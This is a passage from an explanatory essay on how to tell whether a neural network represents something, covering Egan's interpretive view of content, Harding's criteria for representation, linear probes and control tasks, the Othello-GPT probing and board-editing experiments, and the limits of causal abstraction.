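Anders Søgaard's answer is based on structure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his argument that words close together in a model's vector space are also closely connected in our mental representations of the world. Given Newman's objection, this match cannot be enough by itself. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, agrees, but thinks such correspondences might ground content if they play an appropriate role in the model.

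Even a successful answer might not tell us whether a model understands language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by showing that a model refers to the world if this is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière make no claim about understanding. Edge-detecting cells in our visual cortex represent edges, after all, but nobody thinks they understand anything.

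What a model represents may also differ from what we represent. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network could track whatever matters for its training without dividing the world as people do. Our pattern might mean "dog, or wolf on grass", even though that category sounds absurd and people have no use for it.

### Content as an interpreter's gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that there is a fact to discover here. As Wu summarises her view, theorists who attribute content to physical states are adding an interpretation, not describing a property the states have independently. On this view, the classifier computes a mathematical function from pixel values to other numbers, and "dog" is a gloss that helps us see why the function is useful. Someone sorting family photographs might say the pattern represents dogs, while a biologist counting wild and domestic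 canines might prefer "dog or wolf". Such a gloss can apply to a whole pattern without applying to any of its units.

Wu replies that we would still need to explain what makes a system suitable for this kind of interpretation. Interpreting a classifier's states as being about animals is useful, but interpreting the cracks in a pavement that way is not, so the difference must be partly due to the classifier itself.

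Some glosses also lead to worse predictions than others. If the pattern meant "grass", it should occur for an empty lawn, but it occurs for only 10 of the 150 photographs that show grass without a dog or wolf. If it means "dog", it should still occur when the background changes, and it occurs for 95% of dogs on grass and 80% of dogs elsewhere. Egan can accept this, because a useful gloss has to fit what the system does. An interpreter's interests might decide between "dog" and "dog or wolf", but they could not make "grass" a good description of the pattern.

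## How to test whether a network uses a pattern as a representation

A pattern can occur when a classifier is shown dogs, and hardly ever when it is shown empty lawns, without affecting the rest of the classifier. We would then know a good deal about what causes the pattern but have no reason to think the network uses it.

### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues sort ideas about representation into three levels. At the first level, a state represents anything it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals and in a format the system could use. At the third, the state must actually affect what the system does.

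Signals from the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a weighted sum could identify the object. Conversely, we might easily read the texture of a maze's walls from a rat's brain activity, even if texture doesn't help the rat find the food. And a state could be both relevant and easy to read without affecting the animal's behaviour.

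The levels also treat errors differently. Suppose a brain region that responds to faces responds in the same way to an electrical socket that looks like a face. At the first level, its activity represents "face or face-like object", so there is no mistake. At the second, we can call the response a mistake if we assume the region's job is to help us recognise people. At the third, a misrepresentation is a state that makes the system act as if something false were true, as when a robot hand closes to grasp an object that isn't there.

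Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels. Someone building a brain-controlled robotic arm may need only usable information, whether or not the brain uses it. But the claim that a network uses a pattern is a third-level claim. Even good evidence for it may not settle what the pattern represents. Biologists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and controls how the frog catches prey, but they still debate what activity there represents.

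### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for representation in language models. A layer's activity represents a property, such as a word's part of speech, if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if the activity could misrepresent the property. She regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

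Harding takes the vehicle to be the whole collection of activation vectors that a layer produces across a task. A single vector carries information only relative to a way of decoding it, much as the height of a column of mercury is uninformative without a scale.

Her third criterion suggests an experiment. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and we suspect it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. We change the activation vector so that it indicates a noun, and leave everything else about it unchanged. If the model then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, that supports our explanation.

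*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same condition about information and a similar one about use, but drops the condition about misrepresentation. It argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves, and it objects to defining representation relative to a task. Harding's experiment is useful on either view, because it tests a specific explanation of a model's mistake.

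### Probes and control tasks

The weakest test is a probe. A linear probe takes weighted sums of the numbers in an activation vector, while a nonlinear probe has its own hidden layer.

A probe can detect a property that the network itself never computes. If a layer preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe can compute any property that the input determines. In the extreme case, the probe could be a complete image classifier and the "layer" could be the pixels.

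One precaution is a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. Researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe scores 95% on parts of speech but also 90% on arbitrary labels, it is good at memorising, and the 95% is weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech. Researchers can also try the probe on a network with random weights.

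Another reason Harding prefers simple probes is that she treats them as stand-ins for the network's later layers, which take the pattern as input. Those layers begin with weighted sums, so they could plausibly use any property that a linear probe can find, though no probe can show that they do.

### A board inside a network

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs, so a disc can change colour many times.

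Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained this small language model on 20 million games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 and F4. The training data didn't include the rules or the fact that the squares form a grid. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before.

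The model did more than memorise games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games outside its training data was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. In the best layer, a nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about a quarter of them when applied to an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates above 20% in every layer.

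The poor linear result left open the possibility, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, that the probe, rather than the model, computed the board. The comparison with the untrained network only partly rules this out, because training might have made the board easier to compute without the model computing it.

### Black discs or my discs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. Linear probes trained to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for linear probes trained to detect black and white.

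We can see why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × t.

If the network stores m and t, a linear probe for colour needs values of a, b and c that make am + bt + c positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Black discs have the values (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white discs have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The two black sums add up to 2c, and so do the two white sums. No choice of a, b and c works, because 2c would have to be both positive and negative. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, but then the probe does part of the computation itself.

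The 75% figure is also less impressive than it looks. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe could score about 75% by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison systematic by measuring how well someone could predict the board by recording who placed each disc and ignoring all the flips. The linear probe for black and white scores below this floor, so it gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closes 92% of the gap between the floor and the best possible score, so the evidence for an internal board is strongest for the player-relative code.

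"Black" and "mine" carry the same information once we know whose turn it is, so a theory based only on information gives no reason to prefer one over the other. But their formats differ, and "mine" is more convenient for finding legal moves because the rules are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues present the episode as a warning against projecting human categories onto a network.

### Removing a property

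In an ablation test, researchers can remove a direction as well as a unit. In the two-unit code for colour and size, an object with colour 0.8 and size 0.2 has the activities (0.71, 0.42). If we set unit 1 to zero, the code gives a colour of 0.3 and a size of −0.3, so both properties are damaged. If we instead subtract the part of the vector that lies along the colour direction, we get (0.14, −0.14), which represents a colour of 0 and the original size of 0.2.

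Harding asks that an ablation remove the property so that no plausible method can still read it, and that it leave other properties alone. Performance should also get worse in the way we would expect. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Removing information about singular and plural should bring these probabilities closer to even. If the model switched to "was" instead, the ablation would have disturbed information about tense.

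Ablation can miss information that other units duplicate. It can also harm performance merely by disrupting the network, so researchers compare it with removing random directions.

### Changing the board

In a more demanding test, researchers replace one represented content with another and predict the new behaviour. Li and colleagues adjusted the Othello model's activity until their probe decoded a different colour for one square. If the model uses its internal board, it should predict the moves legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves it received has not changed.

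To score the result, they took the model's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler edit, adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activation vector in each layer, or the "empty" direction to erase a disc.

| Edit | Average errors without edit | Average errors with edit |
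|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

These results are much stronger evidence than the probes. Random damage would almost never produce exactly the legal moves for a particular new board. The unreachable boards matter most because they cannot have appeared in training, so the model's output cannot be based on memorized sequences of what usually follows them.

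Edits can still give misleading results. They may push a network into states it never reaches by itself, and so affect its output by a route it does not normally use. A network may also undo an edit. The Othello model changed its predictions only when Nanda and colleagues edited enough layers, possibly because later layers reversed the change or still had access to the original information.

The internal board explains only part of the model's play. From about the middle of a game, the model often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has simpler methods for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the internal board in the second half of a game still worked, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

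Later studies have mostly confirmed the finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained models on two versions of the game with different rules. Directions from a probe for one version could edit the board in the second version almost as well as the second version's own directions.

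*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) is more sceptical. It trained Othello models further on small amounts of data for new tasks and tested whether their answers depended on the state of the board. The models had made legal moves nearly 100% of the time, but they did not rely on the board in the new tasks. This shows that a network can use a representation for one task without having it available for others, which is a reason to follow Harding in naming the task. The result does not undermine the edits, which concern the original task.

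### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests a proposal about a whole procedure, whereas the edits to the board test one variable at a time. Researchers write down a simple algorithm, propose which part of the network's activity corresponds to each variable, and check whether changing that activity has the same effect as changing the variable.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with two pairs of items. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and then compares the two results. To test whether a network stores the result for the left pair, we can run it on two inputs:

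| Input | Left pair matches? | Right pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A, B C | yes | no | no |
| D E, F F | no | yes | no |
| First input with the second input's left result | no | no | yes |

In an interchange intervention, we take the activity that supposedly stores the left result in the second run and copy it into the first run. The algorithm predicts that the answer will become "yes", although the network outputs "no" for both inputs without the intervention. The test's score is the share of interventions in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

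The relevant activity need not belong to particular units. Researchers usually look for a rotation that turns the activation vector into a new list of numbers, swap some of these numbers, and rotate the result back. This allows a variable to lie along directions spread over the whole layer. The method also assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, which the definition of causal abstraction does not require.

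### When every algorithm fits

Without the assumption, researchers may use any reversible map instead of a rotation. Sutter and colleagues prove that they can then match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it, provided some conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are, and every layer must have a different state for each input. Every layer must also be able to produce every output, and the network must have enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

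If each input leaves a layer in a different state, an unrestricted map can identify the input from the state and compute any variable from it. After a swap, the map can produce whichever state makes the later layers give the answer that the algorithm requires, so the map contains the algorithm even if the network does not.

The experiments also included networks that could not do the task, which the proof did not cover. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model has to name Juana as the recipient. Pythia language models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned this, yet nonlinear maps matched them to an algorithm for it almost perfectly, even when the models had random weights. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, since they find interpretable latents in random networks, but this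 version is more serious because the test involves interventions.

This result arises for the same reason as Newman's objection to structural theories. A layer has many states, and if we can choose any map from those states to an algorithm's variables, we can make them fit any algorithm. Interventions don't prevent this, even though the network itself has to produce the outputs, because the map also determines which intervention counts as changing a variable. We can therefore choose a map whose interventions produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

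### Restricting the map

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the score for linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a complex map scored nearly 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this result inclines them towards linear maps, but they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the linear maps may also have learned part of the task.

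A linear restriction would also miss anything that a network encodes nonlinearly. Whether a code is linear also depends on how we describe its content. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance. The second description is more natural if the network is calculating gravity, which depends on squared distance. The Othello model's code is likewise linear for "mine" but nonlinear for "black".

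Another option is to report how complex a map must be to reach a given score. For both tasks above, simpler maps sufficed as training went on. This distinguishes trained networks from random ones, even though some map fits either kind of network. Researchers also disagree about how complex a probe should be allowed to be.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a map works on new cases. The map scored low when the test sentences used names that they had not used to fit it. This is perhaps the most convincing restriction, because it targets the trick behind the proof, which is a map that only looks up serial numbers. Such a map has no entry for a new name, but a variable that the network really uses should work for any name the network can handle.

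None of these restrictions guarantees a single correct algorithm. Williams and colleagues would not expect one, since they see causal abstraction as another way to describe a network at several levels. But even if we accept many descriptions, we still need a reason to reject those that fit a random network equally well.

### Testing units separately and together

We can apply all of these tests to a whole pattern, and a pattern can pass when its units fail. In the colour-and-size code, one object has the activities (0.71, 0.42) and another has (0.71, −0.42). Copying unit 1 from the second object to the first changes nothing, and copying unit 2 changes both colour and size. Copying only the part along the colour direction gives (0.28, 0), which has the second object's colour and the first object's size. We can therefore exchange colour without changing size in this code, but only by changing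 both units.

In a more extreme case, unit 1 is on or off at random, and unit 2 matches it only when a face is present. Suppose half the pictures contain a face, and a later part of the network outputs "face" when the units match.

| Test | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Both units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe detects the face | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Copying from another picture transfers its answer | 50% | 50% | 100% |

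Guessing would score 50%. The pair satisfies Harding's criteria for information and use, and it could misrepresent a picture if something went wrong with unit 2. But fixing either unit at zero would reduce the network to guessing, so an ablation study might list both as face units. Ablation shows that a unit is necessary, but not that it carries any of the message.

The probe in the table has to be nonlinear. Researchers who allow only linear maps avoid trivial results, but they would miss the face. They could safely make an exception here because the map is simple and there are only four combinations to check.

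The Othello model is a less extreme case. The edits show that the network uses directions, but not that every unit is uninterpretable, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for single neurons that follow rules about the board. Some evidence suggests that the identity of the units matters little. Chawla and colleagues trained a model on ordinary Othello and on a copy of the game with scrambled names for the squares. The directions for the two boards were no more alike than random ones, with a similarity of 0.03. After a single rotation in each layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. The two sets of directions therefore have almost the same internal relations but are spread over the units differently.

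It is a separate question whether the Othello model's representation of the board is iconic. Baker and colleagues link iconic format to equivariance, a term from machine learning that means a change in the thing represented produces a corresponding change in the state that represents it. The model partly fits this description because each square has its own directions. Parts of the activation vector therefore represent parts of the board, as the Parts Principle requires, although those parts are not individual units.

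The principle also requires relations between the parts to represent relations between the squares. When Li and colleagues plotted their probes' directions, neighbouring squares tended to lie near one another in a distorted grid. The untrained network's grid was more jumbled, so training seems to have improved the layout. But the edits changed only the contents of squares, not the arrangement of the directions. To show that the model uses the grid as a map, researchers would have to change which squares are neighbours in the grid and see whether the moves it predicts as legal changed too.
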